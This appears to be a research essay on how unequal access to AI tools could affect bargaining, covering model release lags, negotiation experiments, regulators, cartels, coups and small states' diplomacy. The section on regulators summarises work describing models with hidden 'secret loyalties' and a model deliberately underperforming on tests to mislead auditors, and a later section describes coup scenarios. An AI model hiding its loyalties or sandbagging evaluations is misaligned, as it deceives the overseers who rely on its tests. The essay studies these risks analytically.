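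No one has measured the lag in bargaining skill. The lag may be small in forecasting, since the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in the test by Wang and colleagues. But a single test can be misleading. At its launch in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Yet when its weights came out, it was 95 days behind on the index that Raschka used.

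All of these estimates leave out the time before a model is first released. Suppose a developer's staff use a new model for two months before customers can buy it, and an open-weight model catches up three months after the release. Open-weight users are then five months behind the developer, although a comparison of released models would show a gap of three. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

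Model 2 shows that the private lead exists, but nobody has published enough to measure it. Anthropic's August report compared Model 2 with Mythos only in general terms. The company also said that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities, so even its own staff may find it hard to estimate how many months ahead an internal model is.

Competition limits what a single company can withhold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the November measures, Anthropic's chief executive calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei, 2026). If one of them holds back a model, its customers can often buy something comparable from another before long. They would lose that option if all the leading companies held back their best models at once, for instance because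 they were all worried about cyberattacks.

### Having access and using it

Many people who could use a good model don't use one. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the global South. Release dates can't explain this gap, because anyone with an internet connection could use several capable chatbots for free at the time. Both figures are about a year old and are probably higher now.

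Firms differ even more. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 55% of EU firms with at least 250 employees used some kind of AI in 2025, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49. But a large firm counts as a user even if only one department uses AI, so the figures don't show whether its negotiators do. A small firm whose owner consults a chatbot before every deal may benefit more from AI in negotiations than a multinational whose lawyers are still waiting for approval to use it.

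An organisation's own rules can cancel out early access. According to Axios, the Pentagon had Anthropic on a blacklist in June because it considered the company's AI too dangerous for the government's own use. American officials were helping to decide who could use Mythos 5 while part of their own government couldn't. Forethought also expects public bodies to adopt coordination tools later than businesses, and diplomats later still, but there is little evidence on whether governments are slower than firms of the same size.

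Open-weight models have practical barriers too. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs about 1,100 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than any ordinary office computer has. Most small organisations would have to rent it from a hosting company, which is easy but means trusting that company with their negotiating position. A large firm can run the model on its own machines and keep that information private.

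The first step of the worry, that incumbents get the strongest tools first, is therefore true of AI companies and the partners they choose, but less true of other large firms and rich states. A European bank that isn't on a partner list has to wait for general release, and in June it lost access to Fable 5 on the same day as small businesses did. However, the bank can more easily pay for heavy use once a model is on sale, and is more likely to have staff who know how to use it well.

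The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Who | What they can use | When they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at AI developers | Released and unreleased models | As soon as a model works well enough. At Anthropic, research on improving later models must wait 14 days. |
| US government testers | New models and their safeguards, for evaluation | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer takes part |
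| Approved partners | Models with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, for cyber defence | Sometimes before the public. The lead was about two months in spring 2026. |
| Paying customers in permitted countries | The best models on public sale, such as Fable 5.2, within usage limits | On general release, which Anthropic has paused for new frontier models |
| Users of open-weight models | Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo, on rented or owned hardware | About three to six months behind comparable models on public sale |
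| People in excluded countries | Open-weight models and local products | About the same as other open-weight users, if they can get the hardware |

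## Would an early advantage grow or fade?

An early lead in AI tools will probably fade in markets where people bargain often, because cheaper tools with the same abilities soon reach everyone else. A lead is more likely to last if it comes from something a new model can't supply, such as private records, control of a platform or the user's own judgement. Even a short lead can matter for decades if the weaker side signs a permanent deal in the meantime. Hardly anyone has followed the same parties through years of AI-assisted bargaining, so these conclusions rest on theory and on studies of related problems.

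### The parts of an advantage

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp and colleagues, revised August 2026) divides an advantage in AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. An agent is available to a small supplier if it is sold and legal where the supplier operates, and if the supplier can afford it, has the necessary connection or hardware, and knows how to use it. Quality covers core intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition (such as how aggressively the agent bargains) and the ability to use tools such as databases and payment systems. Quantity is the number of agents a party can run.

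These parts can change at different speeds. A council might soon rent a model as capable as the one a company used last winter, but still lack the company's database of past land deals. Using more agents can also make up for having less advanced ones. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which several limited agents did better than one advanced agent, particularly when they used different models and tools.

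The paper also argues that agents could reduce inequality. If capable agents become widely available and keep getting cheaper to run, a start-up could manage operations that used to need a large staff. Skill may matter less as people learn to instruct agents in ordinary language. ChatGPT spread through low- and middle-income countries much faster than earlier, more technical AI tools did. But Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives will depend on their agents more, so faults and interruptions will hurt them more. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, a firm with its own lawyers could carry on negotiating more easily than a shopkeeper who relied on the model.

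### How a lead could compound

A party that wins better terms can spend the proceeds on more computing power and use it to win better terms again. The gains grow with each round only if every dollar spent brings back more than a dollar. Suppose a firm gains $10 million from its first AI-assisted deals and reinvests everything. If each dollar returns 50 cents, the next gains are $5 million and $2.5 million, and the total never exceeds $20 million. At $1.20 per dollar, each gain is larger than the last. Bargaining experiments suggest a low return, because extra reasoning didn't reliably improve the terms agents got. The loop could be stronger for an AI company, which can also use the computing power to train better models and sell them.

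Sharp and colleagues describe another possible loop, in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which attract more customers and generate more data. A retailer whose agents negotiate with thousands of suppliers can test different opening offers and see which work, while a supplier who negotiates once a year learns very little. But Liang and Xu point out that automation multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. The retailer's records are also incomplete, because they show the price each supplier accepted, not the lowest price it would have accepted.

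Forethought expects that people may keep trusting an early, imperfect system and so be slow to replace it with a better one. That helps the developer but may harm early users. A bank that built its negotiations around a mediocre product in 2025 could fall behind a small rival that started later with a good one. But Forethought also argues that good reasoning tools help people recognise and choose better ones, which would favour whoever started with good tools. Other people eventually adapt, but perhaps too slowly if AI speeds everything else up.

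Powerful parties can also influence the rules of access. Even a highly capable shopper's agent can't bargain with a platform that blocks it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* reports that Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times all restrict automated access in their terms of service. Developers tend to find ways around technical barriers quickly, so platforms have turned to the courts. According to the paper, a legal standard is forming in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent would need the platform's permission as well as its user's. A platform could then use its own agents to set prices while keeping its customers' agents out, an advantage that better models wouldn't remove.

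Sharp and colleagues add that large companies may capture their regulators, and that multinationals can more easily afford to comply with different rules in each country than small competitors can.

### How a lead could fade

The price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall, but the price of the best model may not. Sharp and colleagues note that stronger models usually cost more per token, and harder tasks use more tokens. A council that only needs competent advice on a lease benefits as that competence gets cheaper, but a trading firm that needs to outbargain its rivals has to keep paying for the newest model.

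Open-weight releases limit how long anyone can keep a given ability to themselves. The best Chinese open-weight model currently comes out about three months after a comparable closed model goes on sale. After such a release, any advantage one user has over another comes from hardware, engineers and experience.

Small specialised models could erode a lead even faster, because a party might not need a frontier model at all. In a study from April, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters to haggle as a buyer. They used price data on 930 Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer had a secret budget B, the seller had a secret cost C, and they had six rounds to agree on a price P. For a deal within its budget, the buyer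 earned a reward of

(B − P) / (B − C)

which is its share of the surplus. It earned 0 if the talks failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

The model practised against an untrained copy of itself in about 31,000 negotiations. It first learned to open with very low offers, but sellers walked away. It then raised its offers a little and made more deals. Later it opened low again, but by then it was better at keeping sellers talking, and it closed about 90% of the possible deals.

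In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and quickly went up to $56, which left it with none of the surplus. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought the cologne for $30 after bluffing that it could go no higher. It kept $26 of the $32.76 surplus, which gave it a reward of about 0.79.

The table shows how different buyers did on the 128 test products, against the same untrained seller.

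| Buyer | Parameters | Deals closed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 92% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | Not public | 92% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 91% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 671 billion | 92% | 0.32 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 73% | 0.01 |

The small trained model also did well against GPT-5.4, a seller it hadn't practised with. It earned 0.41 on average, compared with 0.18 for the buyer when GPT-5.4 played both sides. But it closed only 75% of the deals, compared with 91%, so the two sides' combined gain fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and the seller's average share fell from about 0.73 to 0.34.

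Liu and colleagues tested only buyers, who haggled with simulated sellers over a single price. A real supplier who sees the same customer every month might not put up with opening offers of less than half its costs. Sellers can also train specialised models. Still, the method started from an open-weight model and an existing dataset, so a small organisation with some technical help could probably copy it.

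A large firm could copy it too, and would have an advantage where prices are secret. There is no large public list of data centre leases to practise on, but a company that has negotiated hundreds of them can use its records to build a realistic simulated opponent to practise against. Specialised models may therefore weaken an incumbent's lead in ordinary goods and strengthen it in confidential deals.

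### Who gains most from AI help

Cheap tools narrow the gap between two parties only if the weaker one can use them well. Researchers have often found that AI helps weaker workers most. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) lists experiments that found this in writing, customer service, consulting and job applications, as well as exceptions in software development and running a small business.

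The small-business exception is a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported in an early version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). A random half of the entrepreneurs got access to a business adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did almost 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* puts this down to the owners' judgement.

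GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a better one might give weak businesses fewer bad ideas to choose from. But negotiators also have difficulty choosing among an AI's suggestions. The adviser might suggest both a low opening offer and a friendly concession, and an inexperienced user may not know which suits the deal.

The most encouraging evidence comes from complaints about banks and other financial firms, since complaining is closer to bargaining than most office work is. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1.13 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The share that AI had probably written or edited rose from near zero before ChatGPT to almost 10% in March 2024. Among complaints sent after ChatGPT came out, firms gave money or other relief in 49.3% of those probably written with AI help and 39.9% of those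 probably written without it.

People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also relied on local differences in internet access and in how many residents speak another language at home. These differences predicted who used AI, but before ChatGPT came out they had not predicted who got relief. Using them, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

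In experiments, 1,010 people acting as complaint handlers were more willing to offer compensation for the same complaint after ChatGPT had improved its wording.

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because people who were otherwise less likely to get relief were more likely to use it. Their higher adoption doesn't show that each of them gained more from AI than other users did. The effect could also fade if every complaint becomes well written, since good writing would no longer make one stand out. Firms can also use AI to handle complaints, but the data end too early to show how they responded.

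Better wording also solves only part of the problem. Richer and better-educated people are more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and attach evidence when they complain, according to research summarised in Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database yields a payout of $1,470*. An AI adviser could prompt everyone to do both.

Results from American courts are less encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. Among these plaintiffs, those whose complaints showed signs of AI writing cited more law but were no more likely to win. Judges dismissed 61.1% of their complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others.

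Cohen-Sasson could identify AI use only from the text, so people who used AI carefully and rewrote the result might count as non-users in this comparison. The AI-assisted plaintiffs do not seem to be especially poor, since they were not clearly more likely to qualify for a fee waiver.

Settlements matter as well as verdicts when judging AI's effect on bargaining. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that, in Shah and Levy's data, people without lawyers settled about 20% of their cases before AI and 23% afterwards. Cohen-Sasson found that the number of cases they filed each quarter rose by 55%. Together, these figures imply roughly three quarters more settlements, though the two studies count cases differently and nobody knows what the settlements were worth. AI may be helping more people enter negotiations without much improving their odds in them.

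AI also may not be the main cause of the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt and weaker federal enforcement, and notes that companies use AI to file debt-collection cases in bulk. If filing becomes easier for both sides, the people companies sue could end up worse off despite having better tools.

Simpler legal software hasn't done much better. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* describes an Arizona experiment in which tenants facing eviction received a link to a website that helped them prepare a defence. The link didn't improve their results, and it made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive an eviction order. Stanford (2026) has since begun a randomised trial with people who go to court without lawyers.

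These results may differ because some tasks require more judgement from the user. A person who has already decided to complain about a bank charge can send the AI's letter as it is, but a shop owner or litigant has to decide which of the AI's suggestions are good, and people who were already struggling may find that hardest. Bargaining includes both kinds of task, so AI may help weaker parties more with writing an offer than with deciding what to concede.

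An agent that handles the whole negotiation would leave its user with fewer decisions, but it wouldn't necessarily close the gap. In the car-sale experiment by Imas and colleagues, people's instructions still led to very different results. *Agentic Interactions* also found that gender and personality helped predict who did well, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Delegation can therefore change who has the advantage without making results more equal. Researchers measured the gains for weaker workers while people were using AI as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that those gains will last once agents run entire processes.

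### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

A weaker party can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. Suppose the lag is 4.4 months, Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, and the length of task the best AI agents can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The first row below gives the earlier 12-hour example. The other rows show the position 11 months later, first with progress at the same pace and then at twice that pace.

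| | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| 11 months later, same pace | 48 hours | 28 hours | 20 hours |
| 11 months later, twice the pace | 192 hours | 63 hours | 129 hours |

If progress continues at a steady pace, the leader can always handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the follower can, but the difference in hours quadruples. If the pace doubles, the leader's tasks become about three times as long as the follower's, because the same 4.4-month lag now covers twice as much progress. The follower would have to cut its lag to 2.2 months to keep the original ratio.

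A wider gap in ability doesn't have to lead to a wider gap in the terms of a deal. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, even mid-range agents captured about 96% of the available value, so an agent that can work for 192 hours could gain little more. It might gain much more in a merger with thousands of documents to check. In such a deal, waiting for the other side to stop improving is a poor plan, but a party that needs only basic competence will still reach it.

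### Deals that nobody can reopen

The harm from a lead depends on how long the resulting agreements bind the weaker side. Suppose a supplier gets a price 5% lower than it should because its customer's AI agent is three months ahead of its own. If the two renegotiate every week and the supplier catches up after three months, it loses about 1.25% of one year's revenue. If they instead sign a thirty-year contract during those three months, the supplier loses 150% of a year's revenue, ignoring interest, which is 120 times as much.

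A three-month lead in AI tools at the time of signing could decide the terms of some deals for generations, because those deals are hard to renegotiate or reverse. After a merger, the new company may close factories and dismiss staff, and neither is easy to bring back. A state can often withdraw from a treaty, but that won't restore the weapons it has destroyed or the land it has given up. Constitutions are usually hard to amend, and the groups that got the best terms can often block changes.

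A party that knows it has weaker tools can try to delay a deal until it has better ones. In the earlier example of a data centre deal worth $120 million, the town got $44 million when the company had a large bargaining edge. With equal bargaining weights it would get $60 million, so waiting for a tool that made the two sides equal would be worthwhile if the delay cost the town less than $16 million. The town would gain less if the company had a newer tool by then, which it might. The company also has a reason to set an early deadline if it expects its lead to be short. A town that gets an unusually urgent offer should ask whether the construction schedule requires the deadline or the company is using it as a bargaining tactic.

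The parties could instead sign now and agree to review the price in two years. A thirty-year lease with a right to leave after two years is easier to correct than a five-year lease without one. But a company may refuse to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a building if the town can soon demand new terms.

Short contracts can have permanent effects too. A small supplier might agree to share its detailed costs with a large customer in exchange for a one-year order. After the order ends, the customer still knows those costs and can use them in every later negotiation.

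## What could unequal tools do to bargaining over AI itself?

Unequal tools could do more harm in bargaining over AI than in most other bargaining, because the companies and governments with the strongest tools are often the ones whose power an agreement is supposed to limit. AI companies might talk regulators into weak rules, or collude against their customers. A president might outmanoeuvre a legislature, and leading states might set the terms on which everyone else gets AI. So far, these are mostly arguments about what could happen. Diplomats from small countries already use AI in climate and trade talks, but nobody appears to have measured whether it gets them better terms.

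### Regulators who bargain with their suppliers

AI companies and regulators bargain over which tests a model must pass, when it can go on sale and what the company must disclose about models it hasn't released. The companies usually have better tools, because their staff can use a new model before anyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. It warns that auditors might have to inspect a leading company's models with weaker AI than the company has. The auditors could then miss a "secret loyalty", where a model appears to serve its users but works for someone else, such as the company's chief executive. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

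A regulator can get a worse deal even if nobody is scheming against it. Suppose it wants a safety test that the company says would take three months. The regulator can't check this, so it settles for a shorter test that misses some dangers. If the company's unreleased model could have run the full test in two weeks, the regulator gave up protection that would have been only a small burden on the company.

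The regulator's AI adviser may also be made by the company the regulator is bargaining with. That company could quietly weaken the model's advice on regulation, much as Anthropic briefly limited Fable 5's help with AI research. Nobody has shown that any company has weakened advice on regulation in this way. The regulator could ask a rival company's model for a second opinion, but AI companies often want the same things from regulators. It could also run an open-weight model itself, if it can accept one several months behind the leading models.

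A regulator can often issue a binding order if talks fail, so better tools don't necessarily give a company a stronger bargaining position. But a regulator with weak tools can be too strict as well as too lenient. With better analysis, the US government might have known, before it imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June, that less capable models could find the same software flaws.

### When rivals agree

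AI companies could bargain with one another over how fast to train new models, which safety tests to run first and what to do if one company discovers a danger. The leading American companies probably have similar tools, but those outside these negotiations, including customers, smaller developers and the public, are at a disadvantage.

A tool that helps companies agree to slow down can also help them agree to raise prices. Both agreements are fragile because each company gains by cheating. The table shows invented profits for two companies that can each hold back or go ahead.

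| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 each | A gets 2, B gets 14 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 14, B gets 2 | 6 each |

Suppose two companies agree to hold back, either by delaying a model for safety tests or by keeping prices high. They do better if both hold back than if both go ahead, but each can gain 4 by going ahead while the other holds back. If a company caught cheating by its rival faces a penalty of 10, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 40%. An AI inspector that raises this chance from 30% to 60% would make both the safety pause and the price agreement hold.

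Confidentiality makes safety agreements and cartels even harder to tell apart. No company wants to reveal how advanced its next model is, so a mediator that receives each company's secrets without passing them on would be useful for a safety agreement, but it would be just as useful to a cartel. Investigators often uncover price-fixing through messages between rivals or tips from employees, and both might be rarer if AI agents did the negotiating.

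A single agreement between AI companies could both protect the public and exploit it. Companies might agree to delay public releases until their safeguards improve, while their own staff keep using the new models. Fewer criminals would get dangerous tools, but the access gap between the companies and everyone they negotiate with would widen. Publishing the terms would help outsiders judge such a deal. Companies could publish the terms of a genuine safety pause even if the inspections stayed confidential, whereas a price cartel usually depends on secrecy.

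Cheaper coordination may still help outsiders more than it helps the companies, because three chief executives can already coordinate easily and a million customers can't. Suppose a price agreement costs each of a million small firms $20 a year, or $20 million in total. If joining a complaint takes an hour of work worth $50, no firm has a reason to bother. If AI agents can find the other firms, agree on a position and file the complaint for $1 per firm, the complaint is clearly worthwhile for the group. Each firm might still prefer to let the others pay, but the agents could arrange pledges that take effect only when enough firms have signed.

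This depends on the customers finding out about the agreement and acting before it does much damage. Businesses will probably adopt coordination tools before the public does, so large, scattered groups may have the most to gain in the long run and still be worse off for the first few years.

People who worry about an AI race argue that a deal among a few well-equipped parties can be better than none. If two companies agree to test their models properly, the public benefits even though it had no say. An agreement among a hundred governments would be more representative, but it might come too late.

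That argument is weaker if the narrow deal prevents a better one. Suppose the two leading states agree to ban the most dangerous models and keep the strongest permitted ones for themselves. Everyone would be safer from an accident, but other countries might have to rely on those two states for decades. The negotiating states also have a reason to insist that no fairer agreement was possible, and countries with weaker tools would find it hard to prove them wrong.

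### Presidents, legislatures and exclusive advice

A government's executive (the president or prime minister and the departments they run) bargains with the legislature over budgets, appointments, emergency powers and how the state may use AI. Courts settle disputes about what each may do. The executive would probably have the better tools because it has far more staff and money. In the United States, it also runs the programme for testing models before release. The legislature could lose its power to refuse the executive, and the courts could rule on the executive's actions long after it is too late to undo them.

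Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe an extreme scenario. A head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development into one new agency, and gains sole access to a huge AI workforce that is better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. The ruling party wins landslide elections with carefully targeted messages. The leader sues selected opponents, then carries out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers. The leader then dissolves the legislature and meets little resistance.

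Politicians already use most of these methods, and AI would mainly let a leader use far more of them at once. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. An executive with almost free legal labour could pursue hundreds of opponents through the courts, while each opponent would still have to pay for a defence. This resembles the bargaining model in which the side with the lower cost per round gets nearly everything.

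The scenario depends on exclusive access, which could arise in two ways. The number of frontier developers could shrink because costs rise, one developer gets far ahead or a government takes over. Inside a developer, senior people could demand unrestricted access, citing security or productivity. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees would need access to the best models, so fewer people could object or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a small group would struggle to seize a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because other groups could keep it in check. They therefore want developers to share strategic AI widely or, if general release is too dangerous, at least with legislatures and oversight bodies.

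Sharing the same model might not be enough if one side can run it on a much larger scale. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, assuming AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. A parliamentary committee that could afford a hundred copies would be badly outnumbered. Using a single supplier is risky too. In another of their scenarios, most officers in an army take advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack it to tell them all that a coup already has the army's support.

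These scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts at persuasion and strategy. Bargaining experiments don't yet show that anyone can gain unlimited influence by using more computing power. Competition between AI companies also offers some protection, because an opposition party can buy advice from one company if the government has a special arrangement with another. That protection would disappear if the government took control of all frontier AI development.

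In 2026, a critic of the coups report argued that part of its warning had already come true in Project Glasswing, which gave partners chosen by Anthropic early access to a model with exceptional hacking ability. The critic accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting in good faith, but objected to a private company deciding who got a capability that could help someone seize power. The critic also complained that the report gives no clear way to tell a responsible limited release from a dangerous concentration of access.

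Glasswing only partly fits the warning, because the partners' head start was for repairing software and lasted about two months. But the critic is right that good intentions don't settle the matter. It may be more useful to ask who could have ended the restriction if Anthropic had wanted to keep it. In the spring, that was mainly a competitor with a similar model. If a government controlled all frontier development, a legislature facing it would have no such competitor to turn to.

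### Finding gaps in the rules

An AI system could read a constitution, company charter or treaty, work out what each party can do and what it would gain, and search for moves the drafters didn't foresee. If everyone has such a tool, they can repair bad rules before anybody exploits them, but if only a few people have it, they can keep quiet about what they find.

Suppose a city's charter lets the mayor appoint acting heads of department for 90 days without the council's approval, and doesn't forbid reappointing them. A mayor who notices this can reappoint the same people every 90 days and never ask the council. If the council notices first, it can propose a one-sentence amendment to close the gap. Once the mayor has begun to benefit, closing it may no longer be possible, especially if the mayor can veto changes to the charter.

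Treaties can have similar gaps. An agreement might limit the computing power a state may use to train a model in any one data centre. A state could then split the training between two data centres and claim to have complied. A negotiator with better analysis could propose wording that contains such a gap, and the others might sign without noticing it.

Software has flaws of this kind too, but a company can often fix a program within days, while a constitutional amendment may take years and need the support of the people who benefit from the flaw. A head start like the one Glasswing's partners had would therefore protect a constitution less than it would a hospital's computers.

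Checking a proposal can be easier than devising it, which gives the weaker side one advantage. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a council with a modest AI model may be unable to design a better charter than the mayor's, but it may still be able to check whether any clause lets the mayor avoid a vote.

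This helps only if the council can see the proposal and knows what to look for. Someone who wants to hide a loophole can also spread it across several clauses that look harmless separately. And the checker has to find every loophole, while the drafter may need only one to survive. Suppose a drafter hides 20 loopholes in a long bill, and the legislature's AI has a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is

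1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A second checker that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would cut this to about 5%. In practice, AI models often make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The drafter can also buy the model that the legislature is likely to use and keep rewording the bill until that model finds nothing wrong.

Checking is therefore most useful when a proposal is public and several groups have time to examine it. Checking gives much less protection to a legislature that has to vote on a thousand-page emergency bill by midnight.

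### What small states have tried

Leading states and smaller ones could bargain over access to chips and models, safety standards, and who inspects data centres under an international agreement. The leading states host the frontier AI developers and could withhold the best negotiating tools from other states. Smaller states could be left with unreliable access to AI and little influence over how others use it. Experiments on treaty bargaining had AI agents negotiate without people, so the closest evidence from real diplomacy is from talks on climate, plastics and trade.

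Small delegations have trouble keeping up with climate talks. UN Today reports that attendance at the main annual climate summit rose from 30,372 in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, while the official documents grew by 27%. This November's summit, COP31, opened with more than 100 agenda items, so two delegates splitting them evenly would each have had to follow more than 50. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026), 44 of the items had some kind of draft text by the fourth day.

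Germany has built free tools to help with this. *Negotiate more effectively with AI* describes an app that GIZ, Germany's development agency, made for negotiations on a plastics treaty. Countries had submitted their positions to an unstructured database, and the app sorts these documents by topic, compares positions and answers questions in several languages. GIZ says some countries send only two experts to read what dozens of people read for other delegations.

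A similar tool for climate talks, NegotiateCOP, launched at COP30 in November 2025. *Small delegations, big impact*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), says the tool analyses thousands of submissions and picks out each country's main demands and "red lines", the points on which it won't give way. One of its designers told the Associated Press that the result was "levelling the playing field" (*AI sparks debate at COP30 climate talks*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2025), but he was describing a prototype and naming countries it could help, such as El Salvador and Ivory Coast. Neither German agency reports how many delegations used its tool or whether any got better terms.

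There are more examples of actual use from other tools, though still no measured gains:

- At COP29 in 2024, young negotiators from 14 countries got help with an assistant called Polly, which can explain concepts, analyse texts and draft statements. This comes from its developer, in GainForest's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs*.
- In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn to set priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025).
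- Bangladesh used a UN trade tool called TINA while negotiating a free trade agreement with India, according to GovInsider's *UN's AI tool helps countries win trade deals*. Kravchenko (2024), an economist at the UN commission that conceived TINA in 2018, says it automates analysis that larger economies can more easily afford.

For some tools, there are only descriptions of what they offer. COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change* describes a bot that delegations can use to track texts and look up precedents. AGNES, a support group for African climate negotiators, offers *ClimateAction-AI*, an assistant that suggests negotiating moves and short statements. TINA's sponsors announced in March 2025 that they would expand it, with a focus on Africa and the Asia-Pacific region (UN Economic Commission for Africa [ECA], 2025). Nobody appears to have compared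 similar delegations with and without any of these tools, which would be necessary to show that they improve a country's terms.

Large delegations can also use free tools, including to look up a small country's red lines. The tools probably still narrow the gap in preparation, because a delegation with dozens of analysts already had most of this information. But Germany is a party to the climate talks, so a small country that uses NegotiateCOP is relying on software from another negotiator. BMZ says the site doesn't store users' questions, which should reduce the risk of a leak.

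Bias in the answers may be harder to notice. For *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024), Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues built a chatbot that used ChatGPT and a database of negotiating documents to answer questions about the High Seas Treaty. When they asked how countries would share the benefits of marine genetic resources, its answers consistently praised the treaty's fairness and largely ignored the difficulties poorer countries would face in practice. They suggest that the model's training data favoured Western views and that the documents over-represented rich countries' views. The chatbot could also miss criticism expressed in polite diplomatic language.

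Ziegler and colleagues tested a chatbot from 2023 and didn't measure how often it gave slanted answers, so newer tools could be much better or have subtler versions of the same problem. A delegation that relied on slanted answers could make concessions without realising it. An assistant like the African group's, which draws on the group's own library, might reduce the bias that comes from documents, but it wouldn't remove any bias in the underlying model.

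These tools may be most valuable to small states for finding allies. In *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'* (Delgado and Fraser, 2026), the chair of the Alliance of Small Island States says its members have little leverage alone but can speak loudly together. GIZ says its app makes it easier to find countries with similar positions. Ten allied states could also divide the agenda among themselves.

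But better information doesn't change how much a country needs a deal. On 18 November, during the talks, Fiji declared a nationwide state of disaster because drought had dried up wells. In *Why we stay in the room*, Fiji's chief negotiator, Michael (2026), explains that small island states still rejected the summit's final text because of its gaps on fossil fuels and finance. AI could have helped them find those gaps sooner, but it couldn't have made it easier for them to wait for a better agreement.

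Refusing may be even less effective in talks about AI. A few leading states could agree to limit frontier models without most small countries' consent, because most small countries don't train any. A country with essential chip-making equipment, or with cheap electricity for data centres, would be in a stronger position because it has something the leading states need.

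## What happened when the weaker side was given expert help before?

Expert help has strengthened weaker parties when they trusted whoever provided it, had somewhere else to sell and had people who could act on the advice. Cheap trade lawyers let developing countries bring smaller cases and take them further, but attracted almost no countries that were new to trade disputes. A computer model from MIT helped diplomats agree on how to share the profits of seabed mining, although the United States later rejected the treaty. Mobile phones raised fishers' profits in one part of India, but messages about prices did little for farmers in another. The US government has published crop reports since 1863, but there is little direct evidence on whether farmers gained more from them than dealers did.

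### Cheap lawyers for trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes rules for trade between its members. A country that thinks another has broken them can file a complaint. The two governments first try to settle the dispute in talks, and if the talks fail, a panel of experts gives a ruling. Each side's bargaining power in the talks depends on how well it would do before the panel, so a government that can't afford to take the case that far has little leverage.

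A complicated WTO case can cost more than $1 million at a commercial law firm. The US government brings enough cases to keep its own specialists, but a country that brings one every ten years can't justify the expense. *WTO Dispute Settlement and the Missing Developing Country Cases* (Hoekman and Bown, 2005) found that the poorest members almost never took part in disputes that affected their exports.

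The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) opened in 2001 to give developing countries cheaper legal help. It gives free opinions on whether a case is worth bringing. If a government goes ahead, the centre's lawyers write the submissions with the country's officials, according to ACWL's *Dispute Settlement*. The table shows the charges in Swiss francs, from ACWL's *Fees*. A country's category, from A to C, depends on its income and its share of world trade.

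| Client | Hourly rate | Maximum for a whole case, with appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 40 | 34,160 |
| Category C | 162 | 138,348 |
| Category B | 243 | 207,522 |
| Category A | 324 | 276,696 |

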